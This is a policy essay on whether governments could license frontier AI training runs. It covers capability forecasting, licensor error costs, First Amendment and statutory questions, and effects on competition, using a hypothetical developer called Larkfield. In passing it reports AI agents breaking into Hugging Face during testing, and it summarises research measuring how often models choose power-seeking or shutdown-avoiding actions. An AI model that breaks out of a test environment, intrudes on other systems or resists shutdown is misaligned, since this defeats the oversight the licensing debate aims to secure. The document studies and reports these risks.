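Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right improves steadily, and the digits are independent, its score changes like this:

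| Chance of getting each digit right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

A researcher who tracked only the bottom row would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. The top row shows steady progress that anyone could have extrapolated. The same team applied similarly harsh scoring to an image-recognition model and found sudden jumps there too, although nobody had claimed emergent abilities for that kind of model. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reported the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

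The experiments do not fully support that conclusion. An applicant can benefit from the argument only if it finds the smooth measure in advance and correctly converts it into the outcome that matters. A ten-step break-in either succeeds or fails, so the licensor cares about the bottom row. The conversion also magnifies errors. If Larkfield forecast 80% success on each step and the model reached 90%, the chance of a complete break-in would be 35% instead of the predicted 11%.

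Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), the score depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model might double the probability it gives the right answer and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen more.

Other researchers found jumps in ability that remained under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints on MMLU and on a Chinese exam called C-Eval. They measured accuracy, along with the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which both change smoothly with the model's output. On all three measures, performance began to improve sharply once the training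 loss dropped below a certain threshold. If this holds for dangerous abilities, a drop in loss from 1.85 to 1.80 could determine whether a model has one. But a company would not know the threshold until one of its models had passed it.

Chance may also affect which abilities a model develops. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On a test of adding longer numbers than they had trained on, the models' results fell into separate clusters, even when scored on a continuous scale. Two companies could therefore file identical applications and get different models. Nobody knows whether frontier models vary as much, because developers cannot afford to repeat a frontier run several times. An honest applicant could give only a probability that a given ability will appear.

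Both sides agree that scores on pass-or-fail tests can rise abruptly. Their dispute is partly about what to call such a rise, and a regulator does not need to settle it. An official has to ask whether the applicant has a measure that changed smoothly across its earlier models, and whether the company has used that measure to predict results correctly before.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

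GPT-4's forecasts mainly concerned pretraining. Larkfield expected another 12 points on its hacking test from the reinforcement learning that followed.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make such gains more predictable. The study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The authors fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly simplified notation is:

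R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. R0 is the share it solved at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited training. M is the number of GPU-hours it needs to make half of the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with R0 = 20%, Rmax = 60%, M = 10,000 and s = 1 would reach 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

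In one study, researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems that a program could check. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the scores up to 100,000, which the actual scores followed closely. A larger model's scores also matched its curve when the researchers extended it from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of about two percentage points either way on the score at which the curve levels off.

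This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the second half of a run from the first half. Forecasting before the run begins, as a license application requires, is much harder, because by the middle of a run the curve may already be flattening. The ceiling also depended on technical details. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, and some training methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. If Larkfield changed its method after filing in October, that alone could make its forecast wrong by several points.

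The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment is weaker evidence about skills that the training did not target. Khatri and colleagues did not predict results from the amount of pretraining or study agents that act over many steps, and left both to future work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted over many steps.

### Rare behavior

A company may test a model a few thousand times before release, and its customers may then send it billions of requests. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions each time someone asks for them, a thousand tests will probably not produce such an answer, but a million such requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

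In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to estimate the risk of rare unwanted responses. For each request, they measured the probability, however small, that the model would respond in the unwanted way. They then took the ten highest probabilities in the test set and converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

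Jones and his colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for the single worst request, the estimate was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method gave estimates that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average.

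Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that nobody has seen yet, but it is a wide margin for a safety decision. If the forecast is one in 1,000, the true figure could be one in 100. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold when attackers learn from their failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, using 30% of 7,725 versions of harmful requests to estimate the worst risks in the rest.

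The bigger limitation for a training license is that both methods need an existing model to question. They predict how that model will behave when many more people use it. A regulator could apply them to a checkpoint or to a finished model before release, but neither predicts what a planned model will do after another three months of training.

### Steady averages and surprising tests

Progress looks much more regular when averaged over many tests. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives an expected best score of about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

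Even this trend was not steady. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have underestimated later scores by a growing margin. The index also tracks only the best model that anyone has at a given date, so it does not predict the result of a particular training run, and a score of 167 could reflect many different mixtures of skills.

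Scores on a single test can rise far more abruptly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the foundation, the best frontier model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% by 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. An applicant who filed a forecast in March, based on the scores available then, would have had little reason to expect a score near that by September.

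The foundation tested Astra again with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, and Astra scored 99.9%. The 37-point gap came from how the testers ran the model, not from its weights. Forecasters therefore have to specify the tools and software a model will run with, as well as its training.

Experts have not done much better than simple trend lines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts were forecasting the whole field without access to any company's training plans, so a developer may forecast its own model more accurately. But an agency that relied on outside experts to check Larkfield's numbers might find that the experts, like a company hoping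 for a license, underestimated the model's abilities.

### How many mistakes could a licensor accept?

A licensor can err by approving a run that produces a model its developer cannot contain, or by refusing a run that would have been safe. Stricter rules reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong refusals.

Suppose an agency receives 100 applications in a year, and ten of the runs would turn out to be dangerous. If it applied the companies' forecasts leniently, it would catch 80% of the dangerous runs but also stop 20% of the safe ones. If it applied them strictly, it would catch 95% but stop half of the safe ones. Each wrong refusal costs $200 million in delay and lost business, and correct decisions cost nothing. The cost of a wrong approval is much less certain, so the table gives the total, in billions of dollars, for three values.

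| Rule | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total if a wrong approval costs $1 billion | If it costs $10 billion | If it costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every run | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Lenient use of forecasts | 2 | 18 | 5.6 | 23.6 | 103.6 |
| Strict use of forecasts | 0.5 | 45 | 9.5 | 14 | 34 |
| Refuse every run | 0 | 90 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With the same forecasts, the cheapest rule changes from lenient to strict to a complete ban as the harm from a wrong approval grows. When that harm exceeds $18 billion, an agency that refuses every application does better than a strict one. Scher and colleagues take roughly this position. They think the possible harm is extinction, so they see no point in judging frontier applications one by one. People who expect much smaller harms can accept the same error rates and reasonably prefer a lenient agency, or none.

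The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many runs are dangerous. If only one run in 100 were dangerous, the lenient rule would still stop about 20 safe ones, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes. Companies would soon point this out to Congress.

An agency would also struggle to learn its own error rate. Suppose that over several years it reviewed ten runs that turned out to be dangerous, and its forecasts had flagged all ten. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agency that missed 26% of dangerous runs would get ten in a row right about one time in 20. In most cases, the agency would also never learn whether a run it refused would have been dangerous, because nobody would carry it out. It could partly avoid this problem by scoring forecasts of ordinary abilities, where results come quickly, although a company that predicts coding scores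 well may be poor at predicting whether its model will deceive people.

### Can tests during training repair a bad forecast?

If officials approve a run in stages, a poor early forecast matters less, because examiners can test a checkpoint and then predict only how the remaining weeks of training will change the model. Khatri and colleagues' results support this for reinforcement learning on mathematics, at least for predictions across a doubling of the computation.

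In the invented example, suppose that tests during training catch three in four of the dangerous runs the agency approves. Under the lenient rule, the number of dangerous runs that go ahead undetected then falls from two to 0.5, the same as under the strict rule, and the lenient rule wrongly refuses only 18 runs, compared with 45 under the strict rule. If each wrong approval costs $10 billion, the lenient rule's total cost drops from $23.6 billion to $8.6 billion, plus the cost of the tests.

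The tests also weaken the case for basing any decision on forecasts. If the agency approved every run and relied on the same tests, 2.5 dangerous runs a year would get through. On these numbers, adding the lenient rule, which refuses some runs because of early forecasts, would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval cost more than $1.8 billion.

This calculation assumes that the tests identify the dangerous runs that the forecasts missed. They may not, because neither would detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

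Another problem is that a test finds an ability only after the model has it. Larkfield tested its model on 27 March and again on 22 April, so an ability that appeared on 28 March would have gone unnoticed for 25 days. The danger from such a delay is probably small during pretraining, when the model does little except predict text. It grows during reinforcement learning, when the model may write and run code.

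Larkfield's reinforcement learning lasts from 23 May to 13 June. If the company waited until it had half of the results, as Khatri and colleagues did in their largest test, it could not forecast the finished model's abilities until about 2 June. If examiners then needed a week to check the forecast and test the latest checkpoint, they would report on 9 June, four days before training ended and after the model had made most of its gains.

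A full set of tests between pretraining and reinforcement learning would avoid some of this, but leaving the cluster idle for a week would cost Larkfield $42 million. If training continued during the tests, the examiners' report would describe a model that was a week out of date.

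## Could a government lawfully require a license to train?

Congress could probably require a license to train large AI models, but it would have to pass a new law, because no federal agency now has clear authority to impose a licensing requirement. The biggest constitutional risk is a First Amendment challenge. No court has ruled on a training license, so lawyers have to argue from cases about film censorship, encryption software and an article on the hydrogen bomb.

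### The prior restraint objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. A prior restraint is a government action that blocks speech or publication before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

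A licensing system that requires an official's permission to speak can also be a prior restraint. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor nearly unlimited discretion over which newspapers could put vending racks on the sidewalk.

Duffield's objection works only if training a model counts as speech, or is close enough to speech for the same rules to apply. The statement Mowshowitz quotes contains no argument for this. Mowshowitz replied that libertarian groups call so many bills unconstitutional that he learns little from the charge, which does not settle the legal question either.

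### Is a training run speech?

In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get a license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 1999 that source code, the text programmers write and read, can be protected expression and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding. In 2000, another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do.

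Later rulings were more favorable to the government. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for breaking DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that the program was partly expressive but found that the order targeted its function. A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the same court had let regulators require a company to register before selling software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The company had marketed the software to people who would follow its signals mechanically. *Vartuli* is perhaps the closest precedent for licensing software that produces words.

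Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applies these cases to AI models. He thinks courts would probably protect the training code, since engineers read and discuss it. The weights are different because they instruct a machine and no one can read trillions of them as a message. He expects courts to treat much of what a finished model writes as the user's protected speech.

A license requirement would stop Larkfield from running its training code on 100,000 chips without approval, but the company could still publish the code and describe its methods. Running the code looks more like operating a machine than speaking. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, writes that the First Amendment applies less stringently when the government regulates tools and activities that help people speak.

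The First Amendment might limit a licensing requirement even if training a model is not itself speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though buying ink is not speech. A developer could argue that its model exists to produce language, and that refusing a license would prevent everything people might have written with it. A court might well accept that the First Amendment is involved, and would then have to decide how strictly to review the requirement.

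### How strictly would a court review a license?

Courts distinguish rules that depend on what someone says from rules that do not. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise in a park, must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A content-based rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts uphold few such rules.

A training license could include some rules that concern what a model will write and others that don't. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a requirement to protect the weights from theft are unrelated to what the model will write. Refusing a run because the model might explain how to make a pathogen is more clearly about content. Refusing one because the model might break out of its test environment is mainly about what the model might do, although a language model acts by producing text.

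Mark thinks a licensing system could survive even the stricter test. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. By analogy, an agency might not need proof of an imminent attack before it restricted a model that could help terrorists build biological weapons. Writing in September 2025, Mark expected some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. The government could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face, though a court might consider it far short of a catastrophe.

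His paper has limits as legal authority. Mark wrote it as a research fellow with a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published it with a note that the subject was outside its team's expertise and that the analysis was a starting point. Also, most of his First Amendment argument is about permission to release a model's weights or offer access to it over the internet. Applying the argument to training is a further step, though probably one that helps the government, because an official who refuses to license a training run is not suppressing any existing text.

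### Safeguards that a license might need

If a court treated a training license like a license to speak, the licensing agency would need procedural safeguards. The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law that required a board's approval before theaters could show a film. Mark lists four requirements from this line of cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

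The 2024 model act would meet only some of these requirements. It allows appeals to the courts, but its 60-day limit for decisions might be too long. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film-licensing procedure that could take 50 to 57 days before a judge became involved. The act's loose scoring criteria are a bigger problem, since they leave room for favoritism. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño, also of the Cato Institute, had the same worry about the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. He warned that the government could use it against companies in conflict with the administration.

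The burden of proof would be the hardest requirement to reconcile with a training license. Supporters want Larkfield to show in February that its run is acceptably safe. If the agency had to show that the run was dangerous, it would often lose, because neither side can reliably predict a model's most dangerous abilities before training. It could more easily defend a refusal based on weak security or an untested containment system.

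A training license would face fewer First Amendment obstacles if courts regarded it as content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city requiring permits for park gatherings of more than 50 people did not need the *Freedman* procedural safeguards, because officials were not judging what anyone would say. The city still needed standards definite enough for a court to check. A license would therefore be easier to defend if it concentrated on security, containment and stopping rules.

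### Forecasts and research

An applicant might also object to writing the forecast, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that even state laws requiring AI companies only to disclose information may violate the amendment, and they describe California as an early test case. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the state their reports on request. The judges objected to making companies give opinions about the harm that content might do.

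Larkfield could compare its application to those reports. The government could reply that a predicted score on a hacking test is a technical estimate about a product, much like the safety analysis for a reactor. That reply would be weaker if the application required Larkfield to predict whether its model would spread misinformation.

Mark sees the greatest constitutional danger in controls on research. If the government classified AI research and then sued to stop a scientist from publishing it, that would be a traditional prior restraint, and the government would have to meet a standard like Stewart's. The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal district judge blocked a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the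 decision.

The Atomic Energy Act treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private researcher, creates it. Mark considers this a possible model for the most dangerous AI research but recommends against blanket bans. The conditions of a training license could also restrict speech. If the agency let Larkfield train only if its engineers agreed never to publish their new algorithm, it would restrict speech much more directly than by limiting the size of the run.

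### What existing laws allow

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for statutes that would let the government license the hardware, creation and release of frontier models without a new law. They concluded that existing statutes do not authorize such a system, although several could support parts of it.

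President Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from industry. That power supports requiring companies to notify the government but not to get its approval. The act also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. In theory the government could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, which would come close to a training license. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, including Biden during the pandemic. The act was set to expire in September 2025, so any use now would depend on a later extension.

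Another section of the same act lets companies make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and protects them from antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use it to agree on safety standards or on a pace for larger training runs. Developers might also use it to adopt the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, though a company that did not want to join could keep training.

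Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy could declare that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce secret information about nuclear weapons, and then require a permit for them. The department would face a First Amendment challenge. It might also struggle to show, before a model existed, that the developer had reason to believe someone would use the model to harm the country.

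Export controls require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technical data abroad, or for showing them to foreign nationals in the United States. The Commerce Department used these controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. It can act within days by sending a company a letter. The department might be able to stop Larkfield from sharing a controlled model with its foreign engineers, but that would not give it general power over an American company training for American customers. The rules also generally exempt openly published software.

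The government could reach training more directly through its contracts. It could require every AI company that sells to federal agencies to follow set practices during training, and perhaps to refuse business with companies that don't. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably uphold safety conditions in contracts because the test is lenient. But in 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts upheld orders blocking President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees. Larkfield could also escape the conditions by giving up federal contracts.

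The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. It could use settlements to impose safety practices on developers, but only after bringing a case against each one.

A president could not fill the gap with an executive order. An executive order directs officials but is not a statute, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in a commentary on a different order. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that an earlier draft of the June 2026 order contained a mandatory 90-day review before release. To enforce that review, the administration would have needed an existing law that let it delay a release.

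### How much can Congress leave to the agency?

A licensing requirement based on a vague statute would be vulnerable in court. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have pushed power companies from coal toward other energy sources, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow it. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that required training licenses under a general power over "AI safety" would probably lose. Congress could answer this objection by stating in the statute that nobody may start a covered run without the agency's approval.

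The constitutional limits on delegating power to agencies would probably let Congress set a broad standard for approving training runs. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935. In 2025 it upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission by six votes to three. The Atomic Energy Act gives regulators little guidance beyond protecting public health and safety and the common defense. "Adequate protection against catastrophic harm" would probably be specific enough under these cases. But it could be too vague a standard for licensing speech, so the First Amendment gives Congress a stronger reason to write detailed criteria than the limits on delegation do.

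Once the law was in place, the agency would have to explain each decision and support it with evidence, which it could do even when the decision relied on a forecast. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions about the long-term storage of nuclear waste, and told judges to be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The agency would still have trouble defending a refusal if it accepted Larkfield's scaling formula for one run and rejected it for the next without giving a reason.

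A more practical difficulty is that rulemaking is slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. That adds up to as many as 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Approval for a new application form can take 208 days before the White House budget office begins a final review of up to 60 days. The agency's tests could be out of date by the time it was allowed to use them. Mark recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from these steps. But agencies also learn from public comment when their criteria are unclear, and unclear criteria would be the greatest threat to a license in court.

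Congress would also have to decide when a developer gains a right that the government cannot take away without a fair procedure. Mark thinks courts are unlikely to find such a right before a model exists, although money already spent might support a claim. If the agency refused Larkfield a license in February, the company's claim would be fairly weak. If it instead granted the license and revoked it in April, with the training run half finished, Larkfield could probably demand notice and a hearing first, except in an emergency. Mark suggests licenses that expire, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. He leaves open whether the government might owe compensation if it barred a company from releasing a model.

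*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), a Lawfare article by a RAND analyst, describes a way to regulate training without approving it in advance. A developer would need a license only to deploy a model, but to get one it would have to prove that it had trained the model safely. Larkfield could start training on 1 March at its own risk. But if the agency refused the license that summer, it would be blocking the distribution of a finished model, which is harder to defend legally because it resembles censorship more than blocking a training run does. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the licensor, and stresses that any of them would need technical staff and the power to act quickly.

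### Other countries

Britain would face fewer constitutional obstacles. Parliament could enact the licenses that ControlAI proposes in *A Narrow Path* by an ordinary act. Judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it. The convention protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security, and it expressly permits states to license broadcasters and cinemas. Companies could still ask a court to overturn an irrational or unfair refusal of a license. Britain already requires every research project that uses human embryos to get its own license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority before it starts.

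In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model AI law that would require a government permit to develop or provide AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. The government has not enacted it. The proposal is closer to a training license than the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission but not to wait for permission to train.

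## Would licensing keep new firms and open models out?

A licensing requirement could be lawful and still do harm if only today's leading developers could get a license. Whether it would shut out newcomers depends on what an application costs, how long the agency takes to decide, and how many companies have to apply.

### How an application weighs on a small company

Part of the cost of applying for a license is the same whatever the size of the training run. The company has to write forecasts, build tests, secure its data center, and hire lawyers and outside examiners. If this costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run but 10% to the cost of a $100 million run.

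Waiting for a license can cost far more than the paperwork. Suppose a challenger and an established company have each rented chips for a 100-day training run, and the agency takes 60 days longer than expected to decide. The challenger pays $1 million a day and has nothing else to run on its chips. The established company pays $10 million a day but moves nine-tenths of its chips to serving customers, so it also wastes $1 million a day. Each company loses $60 million, which is 60% of the challenger's planned chip spending on the run and 6% of the established company's.

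| | Challenger | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Application | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (1%) |
| Idle chips during the delay | $60 million (60%) | $60 million (6%) |
| Total burden | $70 million (70%) | $70 million (7%) |

The cost gap between the two companies could be smaller. A larger run would probably need stronger security and more testing, so the established company might spend $30 million on its application, or 3% of the run's cost. The challenger could also wait for approval before renting chips, if it could then find them at short notice. But it would still have to pay its staff while it waited. With 200 employees who cost $400,000 a year each, a 60-day wait would cost about $13 million, all of it from investors, while the established company could cover its costs with sales of its existing model.

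*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that OpenAI or Anthropic could absorb the costs of complying with a pre-release approval requirement much more easily than a startup could.

A newcomer could afford small test runs like those OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's training error, but it could not quickly build a record of accurate forecasts, which the 2024 model act would have counted in an applicant's favor.

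### Concentration, central power and compute controls

In June 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would leave the few companies that already stood to gain most from generative AI with even fewer rivals. Their article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, appeared in AI as Normal Technology. They expected this concentration to cause several harms. When thousands of apps run on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. A job applicant whom the model scores badly may be rejected by every employer that uses it. The model's owners would also have great influence over what users can say and what they come to believe.

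The paper did not estimate how much licensing would add to these harms. Some concentration existed without licensing, as the paper noted that thousands of apps already depended on GPT-3.5.

Kapoor and Narayanan's figures support the claim that a license could not keep capable models scarce for long. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper. If language models followed the same path, matching a $100 million model would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

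Licensing could limit competition even if it cannot be enforced against everyone, because developers may respond differently. A startup with investors and customers would obey the law, while a criminal group would not. Licensing might also hold back law-abiding competitors for a few years and then no longer contain dangerous AI.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, worries more about power than about prices. The essay began as a critical review of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than that of a computer or a pen, so a regulator that insists on safety will let the public use powerful models only through a narrow service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company will keep the full model, which they can study,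 modify and use to build its successor, so their lead will grow. He calls licensing "a potent centralization force" because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model.

Most of Howard's evidence is historical analogy, but he also puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, which he says even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. If so, those companies could also afford a $10 million application, and frontier training would be less exclusive than he fears. He answers that they would use their models privately while everyone else had only the restricted services.

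Howard would regulate risky uses instead of development, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to separate development from use. It happened during a test, which is part of development, but testing a model with tools is arguably also a use.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control over computing power. One of his essays, listed in Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video* (2023), claims that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "Escalates the War on Computation". In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that making companies wait for a regulator's approval, instead of leaving them generally free to innovate, means fewer products, higher prices, fewer jobs and less learning by trial and error. As evidence he cites an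 account of how regulation slowed progress in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, but he does not measure how many companies it kept out.

Thierer and Howard also argue that enforcing limits on computation would require monitoring ordinary people's computers. Howard suggests that gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model. If each card did 10^13 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 1.2 million cards working nonstop for 100 days. An effort that large would be hard to hide, though a much smaller run would be easier to spread among volunteers.

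At a September 2023 panel (Brookings 2023), Thierer said he had seen no concrete threshold that made sense. He also asked how Washington would control developers abroad, saying that China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 118. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that the list presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors, and that American companies dominated the specialized chips used for AI. Thierer also cited Falcon-180B, a larger version of Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, which had just overtaken Meta's best open model. Hendrycks saw the spread of fairly powerful models to other developers as a reason to regulate computing power while the United States still had substantial influence over the supply of AI chips. This supports chip controls more than licensing, because a developer in the Emirates would not need an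 American license.

Thierer later supported "right to compute" bills in Montana and New Hampshire, according to R Street's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. He says the bills would put the burden of proof on the government and treat developers as "innocent until proven guilty".

### Would a high threshold spare new firms?

Some supporters of licensing accept part of this criticism. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped write the 2023 white paper, told the Brookings panel that regulation might entrench existing companies and make the industry less dynamic. He also thought the risks of doing nothing were tremendous.

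Supporters usually reply that a high computing threshold would exempt nearly all companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained on "some very large amount" of computation. A startup that adapts an existing model or trains a small one would not need a license.

How well a compute threshold protects small developers depends on where it is set. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At the same price, the 10^24 operations that triggered registration under the 2024 model act would cost about $700,000. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval starting at 10^22 operations, or about $7,000 of computing, so a university group might have to spend more on the application than on the run.

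Even a high threshold that stays fixed will reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, and an application still costs $10 million, the burden on a run of exactly 10^26 operations changes like this:

| Year | Cost of the run | Application as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | 14% |
| 2026 | $35 million | 29% |
| 2028 | $17.5 million | 57% |
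| 2030 | $8.75 million | 114% |

By 2030, applying for a license would cost more than training a model just above the threshold. This would mostly affect companies behind the leaders, because the leaders' training runs would be far above the threshold.

Requiring licenses only for runs above a minimum dollar cost, like the $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047, would prevent this. But at 2028 prices, $100 million would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice as many as in Larkfield's run, and a developer could use them all without a license.

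Supporters of licensing therefore have to decide whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a certain level of ability. If it comes from being ahead, the licensing threshold can rise with the frontier, and developers behind it can remain exempt. But if a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous whoever trains it, exempting those developers leaves the danger unregulated. Anderljung and colleagues allow for the stricter approach, saying that once regulators have found models with dangerous abilities, they could identify other training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs do not advance the frontier.

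### Who could afford a frontier run anyway?

Licensing cannot exclude a company that could not afford the training run anyway. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who contributed to the 2023 white paper, told the Brookings panel that academic laboratories could neither reproduce nor test frontier models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its proposed reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters.

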